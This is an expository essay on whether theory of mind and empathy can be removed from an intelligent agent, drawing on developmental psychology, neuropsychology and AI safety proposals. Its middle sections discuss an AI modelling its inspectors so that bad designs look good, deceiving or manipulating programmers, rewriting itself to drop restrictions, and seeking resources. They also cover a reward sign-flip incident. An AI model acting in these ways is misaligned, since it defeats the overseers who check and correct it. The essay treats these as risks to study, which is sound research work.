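# Can Theory of Mind and Empathy Be Removed from an Intelligent Agent Without Loss of General Intelligence?

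## What would be removed, and from what

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Empathy is a looser term that covers working out what others feel, sharing it and caring about it. The question is whether an intelligent agent (a human, an animal or a machine) could lose these abilities, or never have them, and still be good at solving many kinds of problems.

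An agent might be able to design a bridge but unable to tell when a colleague has the wrong plan in mind. It calculates the loads correctly and picks the right steel. It knows that the drawings changed on Monday and that the colleague was away that day. It still expects her to put the pier where the new drawings show it, because it bases its forecast on where the pier should go and not on what she believes. Perhaps this agent is an excellent engineer with one gap, or perhaps no agent with that gap could remain an excellent engineer for long.

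### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who worked with chimpanzees and used it to mean imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Earlier experiments had tested apes' physical reasoning, such as working out how to reach a banana. Premack and Woodruff wanted to know whether apes also reason about mental states. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short films of a man struggling to reach bananas, then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed him doing what would solve his problem. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all her errors were on one film, in which his way was blocked by a box weighed down with cement blocks.

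Sarah's score is weak evidence about whether she understood beliefs, because an observer can often predict what someone will do just by looking at the world. If the chocolate is in the basket, a hungry person will go to the basket. Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper saw that a better test is a case where the person is wrong, since belief and reality then lead to different predictions. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into a test for children in 1983. A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict what a person will do when that person has a false belief, such as a mistaken belief about where an object is hidden.

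In the standard version, Sally puts her chocolate in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, which four-year-olds tend to give. Younger children tend to say the box, where the chocolate really is. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

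*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) points out that passing the task takes more than theory of mind. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not see the switch, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. The child also has to resist naming the place where the chocolate is. Some of this depends on the executive functions, the control processes of planning, holding information in mind, switching tasks and suppressing responses. Three-year-olds also fail tasks that have the same structure but don't require reasoning about minds. In the false-photograph task, for example, someone photographs a scene and then rearranges it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds' mistake about Sally is therefore poor evidence that they lack the idea of a false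 belief.

Bloom and German's other complaint was that theory of mind involves much more than passing this one test. In an experiment they describe, two-year-olds wanted a toy from a high shelf. They named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there, which suggests some sense of what the parent knew. The OECS entry lists five things children come to understand: that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant of a fact, believe something false, and feel one way while showing another. For preschoolers in North America and Europe, each is harder than the one before. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differences of belief.

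An agent can also track beliefs in more than one way. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, draw an analogy with avoiding poison. Someone with no concept of toxins can stay safe, within limits, by refusing food that smells foul. Similarly, an agent might track what others have seen, and even some of their false beliefs, by representing something simpler than beliefs. Anyone who claims to have removed theory of mind from an agent therefore has to say whether they also removed this simpler ability.

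### Empathy, and the difference between can and does

Suppose the colleague discovers she has put the pier in the wrong place. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else feels, here that she is mortified, without necessarily feeling it. Affective empathy is feeling something like what one perceives the other to feel, here a twinge of the same mortification. Empathic concern is being moved to care about someone else's welfare, perhaps enough to help her redo the survey. We can easily imagine someone having one of these without another. A bully may know exactly which remark will hurt without caring about the victim, and a bystander may find the colleague's distress so unpleasant that he leaves the room instead of helping.

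Older texts use "empathy" differently. Premack and Woodruff used it, with little reference to feelings, for a rival explanation of the chimpanzee Sarah's choices, in which she puts herself in the man's place and picks what she would do there. They regarded this as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, with no inference about what the man knows.

A further distinction, between capacity and propensity, applies to all of these. Capacity is what an agent can do when it tries or is asked, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. The literature mixes the two even in its definitions. OECS describes theory of mind as an everyday ability, whereas an Encyclopedia.com entry, *Theory of Mind*, describes it as a "more or less automatic tendency". Butterfill and Apperly review experiments on ordinary adults that show why the difference matters. In one, adults had to say where a ball was, and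 they were slower when an onlooker had a false belief about it, although the onlooker was irrelevant to the task. This looks like involuntary mind-reading. In another, adults were slower to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matched question about reality, as if they had not been tracking the belief until asked. An agent may therefore be able to read minds but seldom do so, and a test that prompts for the answer will not detect this.

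Mind-attribution, the tendency to ascribe consciousness or mental life to an entity, including oneself, is different again. A chess player can predict a program's moves from what it is "trying" to do without supposing that it experiences anything.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence, which is supposed to survive the removal, needs to be defined as carefully as theory of mind and empathy. It is the ability to solve new problems of many kinds, and researchers measure it in at least three ways.

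One measure of general intelligence is *g*, a common factor inferred from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 after finding this pattern, though researchers dispute whether the pattern has a single cause. A second, narrower measure is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. It is usually tested with matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a patterned grid. The third measure, which suits machines better, is how well an agent reaches its goals on average across a wide range of environments.

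The answer depends partly on which of these definitions of general intelligence is used. Matrix puzzles don't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs, so an agent with no theory of mind might do just as well on them. If the same agent is scored on its average across a hundred environments, thirty of which contain rivals, teachers or bargaining partners, its score will probably drop however well it does in the other seventy. *g* is harder to apply. It describes how the members of a population differ from one another, so testing a single agent alone does not reveal it, and whether a social deficit shows up in it depends partly on which tests are in the battery.

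### Four kinds of removal

An agent can lack a social ability because damage to a fully developed mind removed it, because it was absent from the start of development, because a designer left it out, or because something suppresses a tendency while the underlying capacity remains. Applying results from one of these cases to another requires an argument.

Damage comes from strokes, surgery and head injuries. Its counterpart in machines is ablation, which means switching off or altering chosen parts of an artificial network to see which performance suffers. Neuropsychologists assume that damage can remove components of the mind but cannot add new ones, and that the intact components carry on as before as far as they can (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Patients may still find workarounds that use the intact components in new ways. Damage therefore gives fairly direct evidence about what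 a developed mind needs to function, but little about what it needed to develop, since a woman who loses her theory of mind at fifty keeps whatever she learned from parents and teachers while she had it.

A capacity that is absent from the start differs from one removed later, because the agent's other abilities have to develop without it. The cause may lie outside the brain. Deaf children of hearing parents miss much of the talk about what people want and think. OECS reports that they often reach milestones in adolescence that hearing children reach before school, although earlier cochlear implants are shortening the delay. Their case shows that a child can lag in theory of mind because of too little conversation, though it is an example of delay and not of permanent absence.

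Engineers might try to design a machine without a human model, which is any internal representation a system uses to predict human thought or behaviour. For instance, they might keep data about people out of its training. A capable system might still develop a human model on its own.

Suppression affects only an agent's propensity to use an ability. A surgeon who stops attending to a patient's fear while operating can still recognise it. Suppression is the removal most easily mistaken for a deeper one, because the agent's unprompted behaviour can look identical in both cases.

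### Dissociations and the task-difficulty trap

Most of the human evidence consists of dissociations, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. A dissociation is double when researchers also find the reverse case. Davies illustrates the difference with two memory patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, H.M. could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. Taken alone, his case fits a model in which long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something else, which H.M. had lost. K.F., after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. That should have been impossible if information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, and psychologists moved towards models with two routes.

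The same reasoning applies to Sally and the matrix puzzles. A patient who reasons well but cannot follow Sally's belief is consistent with the idea that theory of mind is general reasoning plus an extra ingredient. Refuting that idea would require a patient who reads minds normally but reasons badly. One genuine case of the first kind is still enough to show that theory of mind can be removed without loss of general reasoning.

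Often it may not be. Suppose a reasoning test and a social test both draw on one general resource, R, which is 100 in a healthy person (the numbers are invented). The reasoning test is easy and takes only 50 units for full marks, so its score is 2R, capped at 100. The social test is harder, and its score is R. A score above 85 counts as normal on either test.

| Resource left (R) | Easy reasoning test | Harder social test | Reasoning test as hard as the social one |
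|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The patient in the middle row has lost 40 per cent of every ability. His results on the first two tests suggest perfect reasoning and a severely impaired theory of mind, and only the last column shows that the loss is general. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. Saxe (2008) explains that ruling it out requires a control task that is just as difficult but does not involve thinking about anyone's thoughts. The false-photograph task is one such control, because participants are still drawn to the object's real location but do not have to reason about a belief.

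Double dissociations mostly avoid this problem, but *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two patients who appear to show one even though they differ only in how much of a single resource they have lost. Performance on the first task falls in step with capacity. Performance on the second hardly changes until about 30 per cent of capacity has gone, then drops steeply. A patient with 75 per cent of capacity left therefore does better on the second task than on the first, while a patient with 30 per cent left does better on the first. This false double dissociation can be recognised because the less impaired patient outscores the other on both tasks. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore looks for a crossover between patients, where one is better at the first task and the other is better at the second.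 A single resource cannot produce a crossover, as long as having more of it never makes anyone worse.

Even a crossover leaves doubt about which mechanisms are separate. Two tasks could produce one while sharing the same two components, if each task relied more on a different component. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives an example in which the mechanisms behind two tasks overlap almost completely. So there could be a double dissociation between theory of mind and reasoning even if they shared most of their mechanisms, and only a small part of theory of mind would then be removable.

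The size of the gap also needs checking, because how unusual a gap is depends on how strongly the two tests correlate. If the tests correlate at r, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). Bates and colleagues worked with pairs of tests whose correlations ran from 0.21 to 0.84. If scores are normally distributed, about 43% of people would have a gap of one standard deviation or more at the low end of that range, and about 8% at the high end. Bates and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation hid real dissociations among their patients, especially where tests correlated highly. Loose criteria can also produce false dissociations. In the simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations*, healthy controls often met the usual rule for a dissociation (impaired on one task, normal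 on the other). Error rates were low under a stricter rule that also required the gap itself to be abnormal.

### Three answers

One view is that social cognition can be left out, because theory of mind depends largely on its own mechanisms (in the strongest version, a dedicated module) and an agent can reason perfectly well without it. The opposite view is that general intelligence leads to social cognition, because an agent that is good enough at learning and predicting will come to predict people too, and anything that prevented this would damage the rest of its thinking. A third view is that social cognition and intelligence each cover several things, so the answer may differ for each social ability and each measure of intelligence.

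## The case that social cognition can be left out

Some psychologists and AI safety researchers have argued that an intelligent agent can do without social cognition. The psychologists think that human mindreading (their word for using theory of mind) depends on its own mental mechanisms, which could be missing from a mind that otherwise works well. The AI safety researchers think that engineers could build a very capable machine that hardly models people, and that this might make it safer. Empathic concern needs a separate argument because it is a motive, not a skill like mindreading.

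### A module for reading minds

The psychologists' argument starts from *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module, in Fodor's sense, is a mental system that handles only one kind of information, starts automatically, works fast, and passes on a simple result but not the steps behind it. It usually has its own brain circuitry, pattern of development and ways of breaking down. Fodor did not require a module to have all of these features. He came to put most weight on domain specificity (handling only one kind of information) and encapsulation (being unable to use information held elsewhere in the mind). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the usual example of encapsulation, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

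Encapsulation also suggests how a module could be missing without much wider damage. The rest of the mind would lose the module's results but keep its own processes. A colour-blind electrician may have to ask which wire is red and which is green, but he understands the circuit as well as anyone. If theory of mind is a module, the agent that misjudged where its colleague would put the pier is in a similar position. It lacks a forecast of what she will do, but could plan around one perfectly well if somebody else supplied it.

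The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed the best-known candidate for such a module, the theory-of-mind mechanism. His 1987 argument is based on pretend play. A toddler who watches her mother hold a banana to her ear and talk into it doesn't become confused about bananas and telephones, as she would if she stored "this banana is a telephone" with her other beliefs. Her mind must therefore keep the pretended content separate from what she takes to be true. Leslie suggested that she represents the scene in four parts: an agent (her mother), an attitude (pretends), a real object (the banana) and a description kept apart from her own beliefs ("it is a telephone"). The same format works for Sally, who believes of the chocolate that "it is in the basket". Because pretend play appears so early, Leslie thought that this format is innate.

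To explain why three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne task, Leslie and his colleagues later proposed that the theory-of-mind mechanism generates several candidate beliefs and treats the true one as the default, since most everyday beliefs are true. To answer correctly, the child has to suppress that default using a separate "selection processor", which matures slowly and also helps with tasks that don't involve minds, such as the false-photograph task. On this account, only the theory-of-mind mechanism could be lost without harming other reasoning, because damage to the selection processor would also impair performance on the photograph task.

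Simon Baron-Cohen, another psychologist, divided the mindreading system further in his book *Mindblindness* (1995).

| Mechanism | What it works on | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality detector | Things that seem to move by themselves | Goals and desires ("she wants the ball") |
| Eye-direction detector | Eyes and eye-like shapes | What someone sees ("she sees the ball") |
| Shared-attention mechanism | Results from the two detectors | Joint attention ("she and I see the same ball") |
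| Theory-of-mind mechanism | Results from the shared-attention mechanism | Beliefs, knowledge and pretence ("she thinks the ball is in the box") |

The later mechanisms depend on the earlier ones, so a child without shared attention would have trouble developing the theory-of-mind mechanism. A child without the theory-of-mind mechanism could still read goals and follow a gaze. Baron-Cohen used the model to explain autism, in which some people fail false-belief tasks despite normal intelligence. In 2005 he added one mechanism for detecting emotions and another for responding to them with empathy, so empathy could fail while belief-reading works, or the reverse.

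Fodor's own account of the mind counts against these proposals. He thought that perception was modular but general reasoning was not, because almost anything a person knows may bear on what she should conclude. Working out what someone else believes looks much more like general reasoning. Whether the colleague has heard about Monday's drawings may depend on whether she reads email on leave, whether the site office was open, and whether her deputy would think to mention it. A mechanism cut off from such knowledge would guess badly. Defenders of the module can reply that it supplies only the format for representing beliefs and a few default guesses, and that general reasoning fills in the rest. That is plausible, but mindreading would then depend on both, and a good general reasoner might find its own substitute for what the module supplies.

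The experiments on adults that Butterfill and Apperly review are also inconclusive. In one, people read minds involuntarily, which fits a module. In the other, they were slow to answer unexpected questions about beliefs, which is odd if a fast, automatic module had already identified those beliefs.

The evolutionary anthropologist H. Clark Barrett points out that biologists use "modularity" to mean both separateness in the adult and separateness in development, and that a trait can have one without the other. The modular argument therefore gives more support to the claim that theory of mind can be lost late in life than to the claim that it can be absent from the start.

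### The behaviorist genie

Engineers can ignore how humans read minds because they choose what to build. In *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an AI that understands physical objects and technology extremely well but models minds using only an approved class of simple models. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when talk of people's inner mental lives was scientifically unfashionable.

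Yudkowsky's genie therefore has a limited theory of mind. It might use something like the simplified belief-tracking that Butterfill and Apperly describe, but it could not work out which argument would persuade a particular programmer to leave it running overnight. Yudkowsky gives four dangers that this limit might reduce. An AI that models people in great detail might create models that are themselves sapient and can be harmed, which he calls mindcrime. It might also deceive or manipulate its programmers, use its understanding of AI minds to improve itself, or start reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

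He sketches two ways of building it. One is a cleanly designed AI, possibly able to modify itself, that notices when a problem is becoming one about minds and sends it to the approved class of models. This is difficult because such problems are not identified in advance. Forecasting traffic on a new bridge, for example, partly involves predicting what drivers will do, and the AI would have to notice this before its model of the drivers became too detailed.

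The approved models must also be simple enough that none of them is a person. Yudkowsky thinks there might be an exception for the programmers, so that the AI could represent their intentions better than other people's, though still not well enough to manipulate them. To check the other models, the designers might need a "nonperson predicate", a test that never clears a computation that is a person but clears enough harmless ones for the AI to function. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and every subprogram it might write.

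The restriction also has to last, but an AI that rewrites itself to predict the world better will find that the restriction makes some of its predictions worse, which gives it a reason to remove it. Yudkowsky lists a stable form of the restriction among the things his design needs, but he doesn't say how to make one. He thinks it may be easier to stop the AI from modelling distant alien civilisations, since nobody has seen any aliens and leaving them out should not distort its model of anything else. Humans are harder to leave out, by the same reasoning, because people have altered almost everything an AI on Earth would study.

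The other way is to build an AI that never improves itself and whose algorithms its designers fully understand. Its models would be limited from the beginning, so the designers' main task would be to stop new models of humans from forming unnoticed. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI was allowed to think about it, and never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. Yudkowsky worries about the workload if the AI asks to model some new aspect of people once a second. If each request took a minute to check, sixty monitors would have to be on duty at all times.

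Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital that hardly anyone would accept such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety, except perhaps if the world were extremely well coordinated and every reasonable method of controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. He argued that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble one way or another.

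Yudkowsky had already called the restriction very severe, so on the first point the two disagree mainly about whether anyone would accept it. The restriction would lower the genie's average performance across environments, though probably not its scores on matrix puzzles.

### The argument from independent audits

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a different reason for limiting what a machine knows about people. They argued that humans can check a machine's work more reliably if it knows little about them.

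They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its owners first run it on data from invented cities, some quite outlandish. The designs seem sensible, and the AI supplies figures and arguments to support them. The owners must then decide whether to build one.

The inspectors want a good transit system, but with limited time and information they can only check whether the AI's design looks good to them. If the AI has no model of human judgement, it has little means of making a bad design look good, so a design that impresses the inspectors is probably a good one. If it does have such a model, it may have found a design that suits their tastes and blind spots, and they will not notice because they are relying on the same judgement that the AI has learned to satisfy.

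An AI that models people could make inspectors' approval of its designs much less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's possible designs are good and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI does not model people, the inspectors might wrongly approve 10% of the bad ones, so an approved design is good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the AI has learned what impresses inspectors, they might approve 80% of its bad designs, and the probability drops to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Although the inspectors are just as careful in this case, their approval barely raises the probability above the original 50%.

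Kumar and Garrabrant compare inspecting an AI's designs to grading an exam. If a student studies the material, her score reflects what she knows, but if she studies past papers, it reflects how good she is at exams, and the higher the score, the less it reveals about her knowledge of the material. They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. If engineers keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the AI, they will eventually get an AI whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure toward hidden flaws, since it acts only when people step in to debug the system, whereas an AI with a human model can tailor every design to its inspectors.

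They also worry that an ordinary programming error could reverse the sign of the AI's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its designers intended. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then probably be useless, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would aim at what people most dislike. OpenAI had an accident of this kind in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so when a bug flipped the sign of the reward, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

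Two years later, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said that his main reason was now what an overseer could detect by looking inside a system. He thought it might be feasible to tell an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw little hope of telling manipulative AIs from honest ones when both are thinking about people. An overseer would therefore have a better chance of detecting violations of a ban on all human modelling than of a ban on manipulation alone.

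These are reasons to want an AI without human models, but they aren't evidence that anyone can build a good one. The transit example is an awkward choice because a planner has to know that passengers sleep at night, hate changing trains and will not walk two miles to a station. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the difficulty. Their approach requires a human, or another system that doesn't model humans, to turn the task into a specification that makes no reference to people, such as a table of expected trips between districts and a maximum walking distance. If humans write the specification, they have to understand the passengers in the AI's place.

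Shah made a stronger version of this objection in his comments on the post in 2019. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possibilities, so it takes ten bits to pick one behaviour out of 1,024, and real tasks need far more than ten. The most useful AI will have the most bits and interpret them correctly, so it will understand people very well. Shah granted that building AI systems without human models was probably technically feasible, but he doubted that it made strategic sense, since somebody else would build the more useful kind. He and Christiano both object mainly to the disadvantages of removing human models, and neither claims that it is impossible.

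In their conversation, Garrabrant and Shah identified a further problem with human oversight. If people grade only an AI's results, such as whether a proof is valid, their grades need not reveal much about people. But many safety researchers also want to grade how the AI reached its results, to catch bad reasoning early. Nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of human judgement, so these grades carry information about the graders, and an AI that learns to satisfy them learns about humans. Shah guessed that grading the process might increase the human information in a physics AI tenfold, though he admitted he had made up the number. For an AI that does sales or marketing, it would make almost no difference, because the task already involves so much information about people. Designers therefore have to choose between leaving an AI's reasoning uncorrected and letting the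 AI learn about how its overseers think.

An AI can also get information about humans from its task or training data. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn mostly from human text. But a trace of information about people is much less than a usable model of them. An AI might infer from a geometry problem that the author likes tidy answers, but this would not help it deceive him. For safety, the designers would only need to keep out enough information to prevent the AI from predicting its overseers well.

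### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, contains the most concrete proposal for doing without models of people, called STEM AI. Engineers would train a network only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which partly reveal the network's internal workings, to make sure that it models nothing else. STEM AI is supposed to have no models of people, whereas the behaviorist genie may keep a few crude ones.

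Hubinger thinks this might produce a very powerful problem-solver that is far less able to deceive people than a system with detailed models of human behaviour. But he warns that a model that reasons only about its permitted subjects could still create other models that reason about other subjects, much as a chemist who never thinks about politics might invent a drug that changes how people vote. He suggests either preventing the model from containing any process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, or ensuring that any such process considers only its current step. Either might be easier without human models, because a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

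He acknowledges that confining an advanced AI to technical problems could massively limit what it can do, although a system that solved protein folding or developed nanotechnology might be more valuable than any other kind. His sharpest criticism is that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that could not help with AI alignment. Research on getting AI to do what people want involves thinking about people, and STEM AI is safe only because it avoids doing so. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without helping anyone control the results.

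It is less clear whether such a system could be generally intelligent. Shah agreed with Garrabrant that a machine can do superhuman scientific work without modelling people, and he cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Garrabrant mentioned programs that play Go. Both examples are narrow, so they are weak evidence that a general intelligence could lack theory of mind. Shah said he would probably bet against training an AI to reason well across science in general without learning from humans. Humans already know how to break a problem down and choose what to try next, and an AI that could not copy them would have to discover this through something like evolution. Garrabrant thought the human example might be less valuable, since people can write down some principles of good decision-making without describing themselves. Neither was confident. Their disagreement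 matters because if a machine can realistically learn general reasoning only from people, it will probably learn about people as well.

Shah also thought that STEM AI would not stay safe as it became more capable. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than humans would not turn on people if it did not know about them. But a much smarter system with its own goals might seek more resources in the outside world, find people there and quickly learn about them. Garrabrant saw STEM AI as a temporary measure, which he hoped would be good enough for long enough to develop something better, such as brain-scanning technology.

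### Intelligence without concern

The proposals above are about understanding people. The main argument that caring about them can also be left out is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, roughly, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

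Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. An agent can apply this skill to any goal, whether feeding a city or starving it. Empathic concern is one possible final goal among many, so in his view an agent could lack it and still have any level of intelligence.

One might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that other people's suffering matters, and that nobody could fully grasp this and remain unmoved. Bostrom replies that the thesis can survive even if there are such moral facts, because an agent could plan flawlessly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he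 could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays. The reply works, but partly because Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes choosing sensible ends will not accept that definition.

The thesis is also a claim about what is logically possible. Bostrom says it does not imply that it is easy to give an AI a particular goal, and he describes cases where an intelligent agent would have reason to change its own goals. If potential partners can see what an agent wants, they may refuse to deal with one that would break its word as soon as doing so was to its advantage. Such an agent might do better if it came to value keeping promises for its own sake. By the same logic, an agent surrounded by people who can tell real concern from fake might do better if its concern were real.

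The orthogonality thesis does not imply that an agent could lose theory of mind or cognitive empathy without losing intelligence, because both are ways of predicting people, and Bostrom counts prediction as part of intelligence. An AI that cares only about sand would still benefit from knowing when people are likely to stop it. As a source of motives, affective empathy is as optional as any other goal. But feeling someone else's embarrassment is also a clue to how they feel, and the thesis gives no reason to think that an agent could lose this clue and predict people just as well.

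## The case that general intelligence brings social cognition with it

The usual argument against leaving social cognition out of an intelligent agent is that an agent living among people has to predict them, and a good enough learner will work out for itself that they have beliefs and desires. People often confuse this argument with two others, though any one of the three could be right even if the other two are wrong. The second is that the mental processes used to read other minds are also used for other things, such as checking one's own thinking, so removing them would do wider damage. The third is that an agent with no grasp of other minds is not fully intelligent, however well it does on tests.

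### Working backwards from actions to minds

A learner that watches people can explain much of their behavior from their surroundings, such as why they walk around walls or take the shorter queue. But the surroundings alone don't explain why people open empty cupboards or wait for cancelled trains. The learner will predict better if it supposes that each person acts on a private version of the world, which is sometimes out of date. This version is a hidden variable, which nobody can observe directly but a learner can infer from its effects. The argument is that a good general learner will end up with hidden variables that function as beliefs and desires, whether or not it has words for them.

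The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision. Graphics software starts from a scene and produces an image, whereas vision starts from an image and works out the scene. In the same way, planning starts from what someone wants and believes and produces an action, and an observer can start from the action and work out what the person wants and believes. In simplified form, the rule for this inverse planning is:

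P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The left side is the probability that someone has a particular belief and desire, given what they did. To find it, the observer multiplies the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act this way by how probable the combination seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer does this for every combination and then scales the results to add up to 1. The probability of an action comes from a model of planning in which people usually choose the easiest way to get what they want, given what they believe, but sometimes make mistakes. The 2009 models inferred only goals and assumed that agents always knew their surroundings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added beliefs that could be false.

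A variation on the Sally-Anne task shows how this works (the numbers are invented). Sally leaves chocolate in the basket and an apple in the box. While she is out, Anne swaps them. Sally comes back and walks to the basket, and an observer who saw the swap tries to work out what she wants. Before seeing where she goes, the observer thinks there is an 80% chance she wants the chocolate and a 20% chance she wants the apple. The observer also thinks there is a 90% chance she knows nothing about the swap and a 10% chance someone told her. Whatever Sally wants, there is a 90% chance that she goes to where she thinks it is.

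| Sally wants | She thinks the chocolate is in | Probability beforehand | Chance she walks to the basket | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Basket | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 93.6% |
| Chocolate | Box | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 1.2% |
| Apple | Basket | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 2.6% |
| Apple | Box | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 2.6% |

The products add up to 0.692, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The observer can now be about 95% sure that Sally wants the chocolate and about 96% sure that she doesn't know about the swap. It should expect her to find the apple, look puzzled and try the box.

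Now suppose the observer cannot consider that Sally might be wrong. Only the two rows in which she knows about the swap remain, and their prior probabilities become 0.8 for chocolate and 0.2 for the apple. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the observer concludes that there is a 69% chance she wants the apple. Its inability to consider false beliefs has made it wrong about her desires too.

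The error can also spread to physical facts. Suppose the observer has no idea whether the chocolate is in the basket or the box, and sees Sally, who wants it, walk to the box. If Sally watched Anne hide the chocolate, the chance that it is in the box rises from 50% to 90%. If she didn't, her choice isn't evidence of where it is, so the chance stays at 50%. An observer that cannot represent what Sally knows has to treat the two cases alike.

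### How well this describes people

People's judgements come close to the results of this kind of calculation. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed participants animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but it has only two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

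In a second experiment, participants could not see three food carts and had to infer their locations from the student's search. Baker and colleagues compared people's answers in both experiments with the predictions of their full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the unseen carts are |
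|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from his movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes the student knows everything does badly at inferring his beliefs, as expected. It also does worse at inferring his desires and the location of the carts, so the errors spread as they did in the Sally example. These figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy, so they don't directly show how much worse an agent with this gap would be at finding the carts.

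The last row fits the reconstruction argument less well. A model that uses only the student's movements, and does not represent his mind, matched people's judgements of his beliefs almost as well as the full model did. But Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to people's answers to get that result. For the second experiment they had to fit 48 new ones, and the model still did much worse than the full one. Shallow cues may be enough in a familiar setting, but general intelligence involves solving new problems, where the full model has the advantage.

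A bigger gap is that the researchers built beliefs and desires into the model. The experiments show that the inference works once a learner has the right kind of hypothesis, but they don't show that a learner will come up with it. In 2009 Baker and colleagues stressed that many mental states could explain any one action, so an observer needs strong prior knowledge of what minds are like. Even their human participants had help, since the instructions described the moving dots as intelligent aliens with goals. A defender of Leslie's theory-of-mind mechanism could reply that the module supplies this prior knowledge.

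However, any agent that can plan already has much of what it needs for theory of mind, because it has a working model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may explain others' actions by running their own planning process in reverse. A planner would still need a way to represent someone else's beliefs about the world without acting on them itself. That seems a small addition, and whenever someone looks for something in an empty cupboard, the agent gets evidence that people act on their own beliefs, even false ones. A strong general learner would probably learn to represent those beliefs, though these experiments do not demonstrate that it would.

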